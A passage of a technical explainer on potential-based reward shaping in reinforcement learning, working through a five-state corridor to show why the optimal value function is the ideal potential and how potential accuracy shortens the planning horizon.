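# When shaping rewards speed up reinforcement learning: value-function potentials and effective horizon

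## What are shaping rewards and potentials?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Learning is slow when rewards come late or rarely, and a common remedy is to add extra rewards along the way, called shaping rewards, such as a small bonus for getting closer to a goal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed training animals in complex behaviour by guiding them through simple tasks.

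Shaping can backfire, because the agent may learn to collect the bonus and neglect the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a kind of shaping that cannot change which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state a score, called the potential, which is meant to reflect how promising that state is, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step as a bonus. Whether this bonus makes the agent learn faster is a separate, harder question.

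### Values in a five-state corridor

The usual mathematical model of a task like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can forget how it got there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a run of states, actions and rewards, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ:

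G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The test case throughout is a small corridor with five states, at distances 1 to 5 from a goal, and two actions, "toward" and "away". At distance 5, "away" leaves the agent in place. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise in which a robot in a maze gets a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement at escaping, because every route out gives a return of exactly 1, however long it takes. With γ = 0.9, each extra step would reduce the return by 10%.

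The optimal value function V*(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent acts as well as possible from there on. In the corridor the best plan is obviously to walk straight to the goal, so V* at distances 1 to 5 is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561. The goal itself has value 0, since the episode is over and no reward can follow. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Two equations tie them together, with s′ for the next state and E for an average over chance:

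Q*(s, a) = E[r + γV*(s′)]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Substituting the first into the second gives the Bellman optimality equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of its neighbours.

Two more quantities compare actions within a state. The advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The action gap is the difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions. With only two actions, the gap is the negative of the worse action's advantage.

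| Distance | V*, which equals Q* of "toward" | Q* of "away" | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.1539 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.5905 | 0.1385 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 | 0.0656 |

Take distance 3. Stepping away leads to distance 4, worth 0.729, and that value arrives one step late, so "away" is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. (The gap at distance 5 is especially small because "away" wastes only one step there. Elsewhere it wastes two, the step itself and the step back.)

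Gaps matter because a learning agent works with estimates. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap* that when the gap is small, a small error in the estimates can make the wrong action look best. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that an error of a given size can change the agent's preferred action only where the gap is at most twice that size. The factor of two comes from the worst case, where the agent underestimates the best action and overestimates another by the same amount. Errors can change the agent's choice at distance 1 only if they reach 0.095, and at distance 5 only if they reach about 0.033.

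### Why late rewards slow learning down

The corridor is a simple example of sparse reward, where the agent gets very little feedback on the way to the goal. Sparse reward causes two problems.

Until the agent first reaches the goal, it has no information about which actions are better. If it starts five steps from the goal and picks actions at random, it takes 30 steps on average to get there. In a corridor of fifty states, the average is 2,550 steps.

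After the first success, the news still has to travel back. Consider Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of every action value and revises it after each step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the largest Q at s′)

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Let every estimate start at zero, set α to 1, and suppose for simplicity that the agent happens to walk straight from distance 5 to the goal in every episode. In the first episode only the last step changes anything: "toward" at distance 1 gets the value 1. In the second episode the agent steps from distance 2 into a state that now has a value, so "toward" at distance 2 gets 0.9. The value moves back one state per episode and reaches distance 5 in the fifth.

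That is the most favorable case. When outcomes are noisy, designers use a much smaller learning rate so that one lucky or unlucky experience doesn't change the estimates too much. With α = 0.1, the estimate at distance 5 still first rises above zero in the fifth episode, but only to 0.0000066, against a true value of 0.6561. Even that would break the tie between the two actions in a corridor without noise, but any noise would hide it.

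Real tasks can be far longer than five steps. In the bicycle simulation that Bellemare and colleagues used, the agent has to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. Each time step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful episode typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single step contributes almost nothing to the eventual success.

### From bonuses to potentials

Rewarding progress directly can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a bicycle experiment reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues use this case to motivate potentials. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for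 taking pieces might learn to take them even if that loses the game. They therefore advise against using reward to teach an agent *how* to reach its goal.

In both cases the agent can collect the bonus again and again. Potential-based shaping closes that loophole by charging for the way back. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward of every transition from s to s′ the amount

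F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory these additions nearly all cancel. Here they are for three steps, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, with the discount that each one picks up in the return:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What survives is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a trajectory of N steps, as Grześ shows, the result is

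shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the final state has potential zero, the middle term is zero. If the trajectory never ends, the middle term approaches zero because γᴺ does, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases, the shaped return is the original return minus the potential of the starting state.

The agent can't affect that starting potential. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every trajectory that starts in a given state, and therefore from every policy's average return from that state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

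The table below compares a plain bonus with a potential for three ways of behaving in the corridor, starting at distance 3. The plain bonus is 0.5 for each step toward the goal. The potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at distance 3 and 0 at the goal.

| Behaviour from distance 3 | Original return | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.165 | 3.81 |
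| Step away once, then walk to the goal | 0.656 | 2.204 | 3.656 |
| Shuttle between distances 3 and 2 for ever | 0 | 2.632 | 3 |

The bonus turns the ranking upside down: dawdling beats walking straight, and never arriving beats both. The potential adds exactly 3 to every row.

The same shift applies to the optimal values, so the value of a state becomes V*(s) − Φ(s) and the value of an action becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the advantages do not change, as *Reward Shaping* notes, and neither do the action gaps. A policy within some margin of optimal before shaping is within the same margin afterward.

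Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form can make a worse policy rank highest unless the designer knows more about the task. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with an earlier result, from 1975, that is similar to the invariance half of theirs.

### The potential of a terminal state

After the cancellation, γᴺΦ(final state) remains. This term depends on the agent's actions, because they affect where and when the episode ends. The potential must therefore be zero in terminal states, where episodes end.

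Grześ gives an example of how nonzero potentials at terminal states can change which choice is best. An agent can enter one of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. If the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward from the first state, even though its original reward is 0.

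A single goal is no protection. Give the corridor's goal a potential of −5, and the discounted term for arriving outweighs the reward of 1, so the best policy is never to arrive. (In undiscounted tasks that are sure to end, any constant will do as long as all the terminal states share it. With discounting, even a shared constant counts for more or less depending on when the episode ends.)

The potential must be zero at a terminal state, even if that state is the goal, because the last step has to cancel the shaping reward gained or lost along the way. If the agent has moved to states of higher potential, the step into the terminal state takes back the reward it collected. If it has moved to states of lower potential, that step makes up the loss. Grześ extends the rule to any state where a trajectory stops, including when a time limit cuts it short.

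### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns which policy is optimal and puts no limit on how long the agent takes to learn it. For example, a potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but leaves the rewards unchanged, so it cannot speed up learning.

A potential can also reward steps in the wrong direction. Let Φ in the corridor be *plus* the distance to the goal. From distance 3, a step away now earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 and a step toward the goal earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. The guarantee still holds, so the best policy is to walk straight to the goal. But an agent that has seen only its first few rewards has reason to step away from the goal, and it will need more experience to learn the best policy.

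The abstract of the original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, states policy invariance as a theorem and separately reports that potentials built from distances and subgoals can cut learning time substantially. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the speed of learning depends on the choice of potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards for teaching a humanoid robot to run, and found that it converged only marginally faster. Its main benefit in that task was robustness, which made the shaping rewards much easier to tune.

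## Why is the optimal value function the ideal potential?

Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that theorists have only limited results on when shaping makes a task easier to solve, mostly for particular constructions. The usual advice on choosing a potential comes from Ng and colleagues (1999), who singled out V* as especially good. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) report in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that Ng and colleagues also expected potentials far from V* to be useful. The case for calling V* ideal rests on its effect on the shaped task's values and rewards.

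### Shaping with V* turns the reward into the advantage

The telescoping sum already implies that shaping lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s). The Bellman equation gives the same result, and it also shows what happens within a single step. Klassen sets out the derivation. Start with the original task:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ × the largest Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) to the reward and take it off again from the values at the next state. (Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can go inside "the largest" without changing which action wins.)

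Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × the largest (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The quantity Q* − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards that equation has only one solution, so

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

shaped V*(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

Now let Φ be V* itself. The shaped optimal value becomes zero in every state, and V* is the only potential that achieves this. The average shaped reward for taking action a in state s becomes

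E[r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

which is the advantage, so optimal actions pay 0 on average and all others pay less. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove it this way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, came to it from the other side. They asked what happens when someone uses the advantage as a reward by mistake, and found that this amounts to shaping with V*.

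In the corridor, a step toward the goal from distance 3 gives no original reward and leads to a state with value 0.9, so the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A step away leads to a state with value 0.729, so the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539. At every distance, the shaped reward is 0 for moving toward the goal and the negative of the action gap for moving away: −0.19, −0.171, −0.1539, −0.1385 and −0.0656 at distances 1 to 5.

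Even the step into the goal gives a shaped reward of 0, because the original reward of 1 cancels the drop of 1 in potential. An agent that acts optimally in this shaped corridor therefore receives a reward of 0 at every step.

### One step is enough

Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the invariance guarantee covers whole episodes but not single steps. With V* as the potential, a single step is enough to rank the actions correctly. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that if the best reward available in every state is exactly 0, the action with the best immediate reward is optimal.

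No reward is above 0, so no plan can return more than 0. Every state has an action with a reward of 0, so an agent that always takes such an action gets a return of exactly 0. The optimal value is therefore 0 in every state, including the next one, so an action's optimal value is just its immediate reward.

The agent's own discount factor therefore stops mattering, because discounting zero gives zero, though the shaping reward must still use the original γ. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe the effect as shortening the planning horizon to one step. They also note that searching for the policy with the best *total* shaped return could be as hard as before, because that total differs from the original only by the potential of the starting state. So an agent has to use the immediate rewards to benefit from the shaping.

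Ng and colleagues remarked that shaping with V* makes learning easier because every state's value becomes zero, leaving the agent to learn only the nonzero action values. Zou and colleagues find this explanation inadequate, since an agent can't know in advance which action values are zero. They attribute the benefit to easier credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions produced a result. After shaping with V*, a bad action immediately gives a negative expected reward, so the agent can penalize it without considering whether it might lead to something better later. They conclude that V* is optimal for both credit assignment and learning efficiency. Their proof supports only the claim about credit assignment, because it establishes the sign of the expected rewards but not how many steps any algorithm needs.

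Knox and colleagues compared how fast Q-learning learned with different rewards in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, training for 1,600 episodes in each. The grids had up to 10 by 15 cells, with one success cell and various good and bad objects. Q-learning learned faster with the exact advantage as reward than with the original reward. With an approximate advantage, fitted to 100,000 pairwise comparisons of trajectory segments, its speed was between the two.

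All the estimates in that experiment started at zero, which is exactly the right value for every optimal action after shaping with V*. This may explain part of the result. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses agents that usually take the action they rate best and sometimes take a random one. It argues that potential-based shaping does not affect the efficiency of this kind of exploration, because shaping does not change how policies compare in total return. The paper attributes the gains that others have observed to initial estimates that are too high or too low.

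### Value iteration has nothing left to do

If the agent has a complete model of the task (all the transition probabilities and rewards), it can compute V* by value iteration, without acting. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, applies the Bellman equation to all states at once, and repeats. Each round is called a sweep.

In the original corridor, with all guesses starting at zero, the correct values move back one state per sweep, as they did per episode in the Q-learning example, and all the values are correct after the fifth sweep. If the potential is V*, the correct shaped values are all zero, so guesses that start at zero are already correct and need no sweeps.

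Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend this to imperfect potentials. Let V₀ be the starting guess, and let the distance between two value functions be their largest difference in any state. Their proposition is that if V₀ is at least as close to V* − Φ, the correct answer in the shaped task, as it is to V*, the correct answer in the original task, value iteration needs fewer sweeps in the shaped task to guarantee a given accuracy. Strictly, it could need equally many, for instance if the two distances are equal.

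In the proof, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after n sweeps the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. A smaller initial error therefore gives a smaller bound.

But a smaller bound does not always mean fewer sweeps. A potential of 0.5 at every distance in the corridor and 0 at the goal contains no information about which way to go. It still cuts the largest initial error from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the number of sweeps that guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 from 44 to 38. The number actually needed is five with or without this potential, because the correct value still has to travel from the goal to distance 5.

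The more important limitation is that sweeps are computations the agent can perform only with a model. A learning agent usually lacks one and must learn from experience. Canonaco and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition implies only computational savings, and they use other arguments for sample efficiency.

### What an agent with V* still has to find out

V* assigns values to states, but the agent has to choose actions. Suppose that two unlabelled buttons move the agent along the corridor. At distance 3, the neighbouring states are worth 0.9 and 0.729. The agent should move to the first, but it can't tell from these values which button takes it there. Zou and colleagues make the general point that state values do not determine a policy without the transition model.

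Müller and Kudenko call V* intuitively the best guidance that a score for states can offer, but their agent still has to explore to discover which actions give zero reward. The corridor is deterministic, so trying each button once in each of the five states, ten tries in all, reveals every advantage. With a hundred buttons, the agent might need a hundred tries per state. The number of tries needed to judge a state's actions still depends on how many there are, though no longer on how far away the goal is.

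Randomness makes learning harder still, because the shaped reward equals the advantage only on average. Suppose that in one state of another task, again with γ = 0.9, the agent can play safe or gamble. Playing safe leads to a state worth 0.5. Gambling leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.4 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Neither action gives an immediate reward. Playing safe is therefore worth 0.45 and gambling 0.36, so V* of the original state is 0.45 and the advantage of gambling is −0.09.

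With V* as the potential, playing safe always gives a reward of 0. Gambling gives +0.45 four times in ten and −0.45 six times in ten, for an average of −0.09. Playing safe is therefore optimal, but a single lucky gamble looks much better. Even after 100 gambles, the agent's estimate of the average reward from gambling would typically be off by about 0.044, or half the gap between the two actions.

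Knox and colleagues give the general formula for this luck. In discounted form it is r + γV*(s′) − Q*(s, a), the difference between how the step turned out and how such steps turn out on average. Zou and colleagues accept that individual rewards can have the wrong sign, but argue that learning algorithms average over batches of experience anyway. Shaping helps with this averaging because an agent that looks only at the immediate shaped reward has to average out the luck of just one step, while a return in the original task contains the luck of every step up to the end of the episode.

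### Other potentials that make one-step choice optimal

Only V* reduces all the shaped values to zero. Many other potentials make the best immediate reward point to an optimal action. To see which, write the potential as V* plus an error δ(s). The expected shaped reward becomes

A*(s, a) + γE[δ(s′)] − δ(s)

The last term is the same for every action in the state, so it can't affect the choice. Errors can change the choice only if some actions lead to states with larger errors than others do. One-step choice remains optimal as long as these differences, after discounting, are too small to offset a worse action's negative advantage.

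The table lists five potentials in the corridor, each equal to 0 at the goal. The last column gives V* − Φ at distance 5, the value the agent would still have to learn there.

| Potential | Distance 1: toward / away | Distance 3: toward / away | Value left at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 0 / −0.19 | 0 / −0.154 | 0 |
| Half of V* | 0.5 / −0.095 | 0 / −0.077 | 0.328 |
| V* + 0.2 | −0.2 / −0.21 | −0.02 / −0.174 | −0.2 |
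| V* + 0.3 | −0.3 / −0.22 | −0.03 / −0.184 | −0.3 |
| Minus the distance | 2 / −0.8 | 1.2 / −0.6 | 5.656 |

Four of the five make "toward" the better immediate choice at every distance. The exception is V* + 0.3, which fails at distance 1.

Adding a constant to the potential looks harmless, and Müller and Kudenko note that it keeps the potential's preferences between states. The exception is the terminal state, whose potential must stay at zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out the effect of adding a constant c: the shaping reward falls by c(1 − γ) on an ordinary step, but by the full c on a step into a terminal state. In the corridor this makes the step into the goal look worse than a step away once c exceeds about 0.21. (Entering the goal is still the best policy.)

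The last row is the most useful in practice because a designer can count the steps to the goal without knowing the discount factor or the size of the reward. The distance potential works in the corridor because it ranks the states in the same order as V*. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) extends this idea to proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It proposes that the ideal potential for a partly written proof could be any increasing function of its value.

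Such a function doesn't always make one-step choice optimal. Suppose the potential in the gamble above is the square of V*. The potential is then 0.25 after playing safe but averages 0.4 after gambling, so the gamble now has the better expected immediate reward. Ordering the states correctly is enough when actions have deterministic outcomes and the only reward comes at the goal. When outcomes are random or there are rewards along the way, the sizes of the differences in potential also matter.

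### Isn't this circular?

Anyone who has V* has more or less solved the task already. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, arguing that using V* as the potential is impractical for learning a single task because it requires the optimal solution in advance.

The objection holds in full for an agent that has both the exact V* and the transition model. Such an agent can find the best action in each state by looking one step ahead, so it doesn't need shaping. An agent with only V* still has to learn what its actions do. Knox and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone already has the advantage function. That person can pick the action with the highest advantage, so running a learning algorithm on the function wastes computation and experience.

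The standard reply is that V* is a target to approximate. Klassen draws this lesson from the 1999 paper and shows how its experiments applied it. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 for every step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and is otherwise in a random direction, so the agent makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move. A reasonable estimate of V* is therefore minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

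In a harder version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which gives five stages. An agent that has completed n stages is on average halfway through the next one, so if the whole task takes about t steps, the estimate is −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5. Neither formula requires solving the task first.

Designers can also estimate the optimal values by solving an easier problem. Canonaco and colleagues reduce a maze of eight rooms to a small task whose states are the rooms, then use the small task's optimal values as the potential for the full maze. Zou and colleagues learn a potential from a collection of similar tasks and apply it to new ones. The Lean paper has no access to the true values and treats its formula as a "normative model", a guide to what a good learning signal should be.

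Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential to a constant η times the agent's current estimate of V*, and update the potential as the estimate improves. They prove convergence for positive η only when η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For these values, the potential converges to η/(1 + η) times V*, which is less than 5% of the ideal potential when γ = 0.9.

The best potential also depends on the learner. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, the value function of the agent's current policy is a better potential than V*. V* describes what a state is worth to an agent that already knows how to behave. For an agent that is still learning, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* that the value worth signalling combines the value of being in a state, given what the agent believed at the start, with the value of the information it has gathered since.

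Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a certain reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of holding better food. If the bush is empty, the trip is a mistake under V* for the true situation, and shaping with that V* would penalize the caterpillar for going to look. But if the caterpillar cares enough about the future, looking is the best decision given what it knows, because it can stay at a good bush forever and return from an empty one. A designer who knows what is in the bush can build that knowledge into V*, but otherwise the potential would also need to depend on what the caterpillar has seen so far.

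## How does a potential shorten the horizon an agent must reason over?

With V* as the potential, the immediate shaped reward is enough to find the best action. Designers usually have only an estimate of V*, so the agent may have to look further ahead, and how much further depends on the errors in the estimate. The effect is easiest to work out for an agent that has a model of the task and plans with it. (Learning algorithms do not automatically take advantage of a shorter horizon.)

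Suppose the agent plans H steps ahead. It finds the policy with the highest expected return over the next H steps, takes that policy's first action, and replans from the state it reaches. Its lookahead horizon is the smallest H for which that first action is optimal. In the original corridor, the lookahead horizon at distance 5 is 5, because all shorter plans fail to reach the goal and return 0.

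Short horizons save computation. With two actions, there are 32 possible five-step sequences and about a million twenty-step ones. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) note in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed to search a tree of action sequences generally grows exponentially with its depth. It grows only linearly if the agent can update every state in turn, as value iteration does.

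### The potential scores the end of a plan

When the agent adds up the shaped rewards along a plan, the potentials between the first state and the last cancel, as they did over a whole trajectory. This leaves

H-step shaped return = H-step original return + γᴴΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

At the end of an episode, the middle term was a nuisance that the designer had to remove by setting the final potential to zero. Here the episode carries on after the plan stops, and the term stands in for the rewards still to come. (If the plan reaches a terminal state, there are none to come, and the potential there is zero as before.)

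All plans from the same state start with the same potential, so it can't affect the choice between them. Planning H steps with shaped rewards is therefore the same as planning H steps with the original rewards and adding γᴴ times the potential of the state where the plan ends. Sun and colleagues derive the same identity for costs instead of rewards.

With the original rewards, every two-step plan returns 0 for an agent at distance 5 in the corridor. With V* as the potential, two steps toward the goal end at distance 3, which is worth 0.81, so the plan scores 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.6561. The best plan that starts with "away" ends at distance 4 and scores 0.81 × 0.729 = 0.5905. These scores equal Q* for the two actions, even though the better plan ends three steps short of the goal.

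The same holds for any H, because applying the Bellman equation H times splits V* into H steps of reward plus the discounted V* of the state that follows. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the plan and V* must use the same discount factor.

Engineers used this arrangement long before they connected it with shaping. In model predictive control, a controller chooses a short sequence of actions to minimize their cost plus an estimate of all later costs, carries out the first action and then plans again. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a very similar design. It searches many moves ahead and uses a neural network to score the positions where the search stops. He reports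 a prevailing belief that the long search contributes more to the strength of such chess programs than the network does.

### How accurate does the potential have to be?

If the potential is always within ε of V*, its error at the final state changes a plan's score by at most γᴴε. An action's score is the score of the best plan that begins with it, so it is also within γᴴε of Q*.

As with any estimated action values, the best action is sure to come out ahead if the action gap Δ is more than twice the largest error:

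2γᴴε < Δ

Solving for H gives the guaranteed horizon, the smallest whole number of steps above

ln(2ε/Δ) / ln(1/γ)

or one step if that is larger. The table uses γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, V* can be anything from 0 to 100, so an agent without a potential has an ε of up to 100.

| Largest error in the potential | Guaranteed horizon |
|---|---|
| 100 (no potential) | 528 steps |
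| 10 | 299 steps |
| 1 | 69 steps |
| Below about 0.505 | 1 step |

The guaranteed horizon shrinks only with the logarithm of the potential's error. Cutting the error tenfold shortens the horizon by about 229 steps, and halving it shortens the horizon by about 69, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 1 to 0.5. The guarantee covers one-step choice only when the potential is accurate to within about half the action gap.

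These figures are also somewhat pessimistic. In a task without terminal states, an error that is the same everywhere does not affect which action the agent chooses, so the condition becomes γᴴ × (highest error − lowest error) < Δ. With no potential, the highest and lowest errors differ by at most 100, so 459 steps are enough.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) proves a bound with the same property for agents that shorten their horizon with a smaller discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. In the paper's example, an agent starts on a chain of ten states, close to a small reward on its left. The better route leads right, through a penalty. The agent's discount factor is halved, and a guess at V* accounts for the later rewards that now carry less weight.

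One guess is the value function of a short-sighted policy, and with it the agent fails to find the best route. The other is the value function of a random policy. That policy earns even less from the starting state, but its values follow the same trend as V*, and with them the agent finds the best route.

Canonaco and colleagues give a similar-looking formula for a different quantity, the length episodes must have so that cutting them off doesn't change which policy is best. It uses the difference in return between the best and second-best policies, and it depends on the potential only through the potential's largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, rewards from 0 to 1 and a difference of 1, the formula gives 459 steps without a potential and 528 with one that ranges up to 100. It would give 528 even if that potential were V*, because it doesn't account for how accurate the potential is.

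### What wrong choices can cost

If some gaps are smaller than 2γᴴε, the agent may choose a worse action, but only one whose advantage is at least −2γᴴε, so the loss from each mistake is bounded.

To add up these costs, recall that shaping with V* turns the expected reward into the advantage and lowers a policy's return by V* of the starting state. The amount by which a policy falls short of V* is therefore the discounted sum of the advantages it gives up. Each is at most 2γᴴε, and 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so

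total loss ≤ 2γᴴε/(1 − γ)

Efroni and colleagues show that an H-step choice using Φ is the same as a one-step choice using the potential produced by applying H − 1 sweeps of value iteration to Φ. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Substituting the reduced error for ε in the standard one-step bound, 2γε/(1 − γ), is another way to derive the same result.

This guarantee requires a long horizon. With γ = 0.99 and returns as high as 100, keeping the total loss to 1 requires a horizon of 986 steps without a potential. A potential with an error of 10 reduces this to 757 steps, and one with an error of 1 reduces it to 528.

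Sun and colleagues use an example with two rows of states to show that the one-step bound can't be improved in general. The agent can move to either row from any state, and each visit has cost 0 in the upper row and 1 in the lower. The true future costs are also 0 for the upper row and 1 for the lower. If the estimates are slightly above 0.5 for the upper row and slightly below 0.5 for the lower, they are wrong by only about 0.5 but reverse the order of the rows. An agent that looks one step ahead then moves to the lower row every time, which adds 99 to the total discounted cost when γ = 0.99. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the upper row, because its plan includes the cost of visiting the lower row.

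*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) states a smaller bound for H-step planning, with 1 − γᴴ in the denominator instead of 1 − γ, and applies it to agents that replan after every step. Sun and colleagues derive the same expression, but their argument requires the agent to carry out all H steps before replanning. An agent that replans after every step can do worse, because it can keep putting off the useful part of its plan.

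For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent plans two steps ahead. It is in a room where each step of waiting gives a reward of −1.6. It can also leave through a hallway into a garden, where it then stays, and all of these steps give a reward of 0. V* is 0 everywhere, but the potential is +1 in the hallway and −1 in the room and the garden.

- Leaving now ends in the garden and scores 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81.
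- Waiting once and then leaving ends in the hallway and scores −1.6 + 0.81 = −0.79.

The agent waits, which returns it to the same position, so it keeps waiting and never leaves. Its total loss is 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16, which exceeds the smaller bound of about 8.5 but is within the bound with 1 − γ, which is 16.2. If the agent had carried out its whole plan, it would have lost only 1.6.

### A potential that is too large

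The bounds are for errors that fall in the worst possible places. In a particular task, the shape of the error matters as much as its size. A simple example is a potential with the right pattern but the wrong scale.

Let the potential in the corridor be c times V*, with the goal's potential fixed at 0 as always. At distances greater than 1, one-step choice is right for any positive c, because the potential rises toward the goal. At distance 1, the step into the goal scores 1 whatever c is, and a step away scores 0.9 × c × 0.9 = 0.81c. One-step choice is therefore right at every distance as long as c is between 0 and 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

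A potential of one hundredth of V* would be enough. But when the potential is twice V* (c = 2), the agent next to the goal prefers to step away, because the shaped reward is −0.38 for stepping away and −1 for entering the goal. Entering the goal gives up a potential of 2 for a reward of 1.

Planning further ahead reduces the attraction of staying outside, because the potential at the end of the plan counts for less. For the agent at distance 1, entering the goal scores 1 at every H. The best plan that begins by stepping away scores:

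| Steps planned | Best plan that begins with "away" |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.62 |
| 3 or 4 | 1.31 |
| 5 or 6 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.86 |

Up to six steps, the best of these plans stays out of the goal and stops at distance 1 or 2, where the potential is high. With seven steps, entering the goal finally wins. The lookahead horizon next to the goal is therefore 7, although the goal is one step away. (The general formula is much more cautious. With an error of 1 and a gap of 0.19, it guarantees the right choice only from 23 steps.)

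An agent that plans the same number of steps everywhere needs even more. With seven steps, the agent at distance 2 can score more by wandering than by reaching the goal, and the best wandering plans can begin in either direction, so the two actions tie. The same happens at distances 3, 4 and 5 with eight, nine and ten steps, respectively. "Toward" is strictly better at every distance only with 11 or more steps. Five steps are enough without any potential, so for this planner, doubling the ideal potential is worse than using none.

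### A potential that ignores a wall

Negative distance to the goal is a natural potential for navigation. On open ground, where the agent can walk straight to the goal, it equals V* if each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. One-step lookahead is then enough to choose an optimal action.

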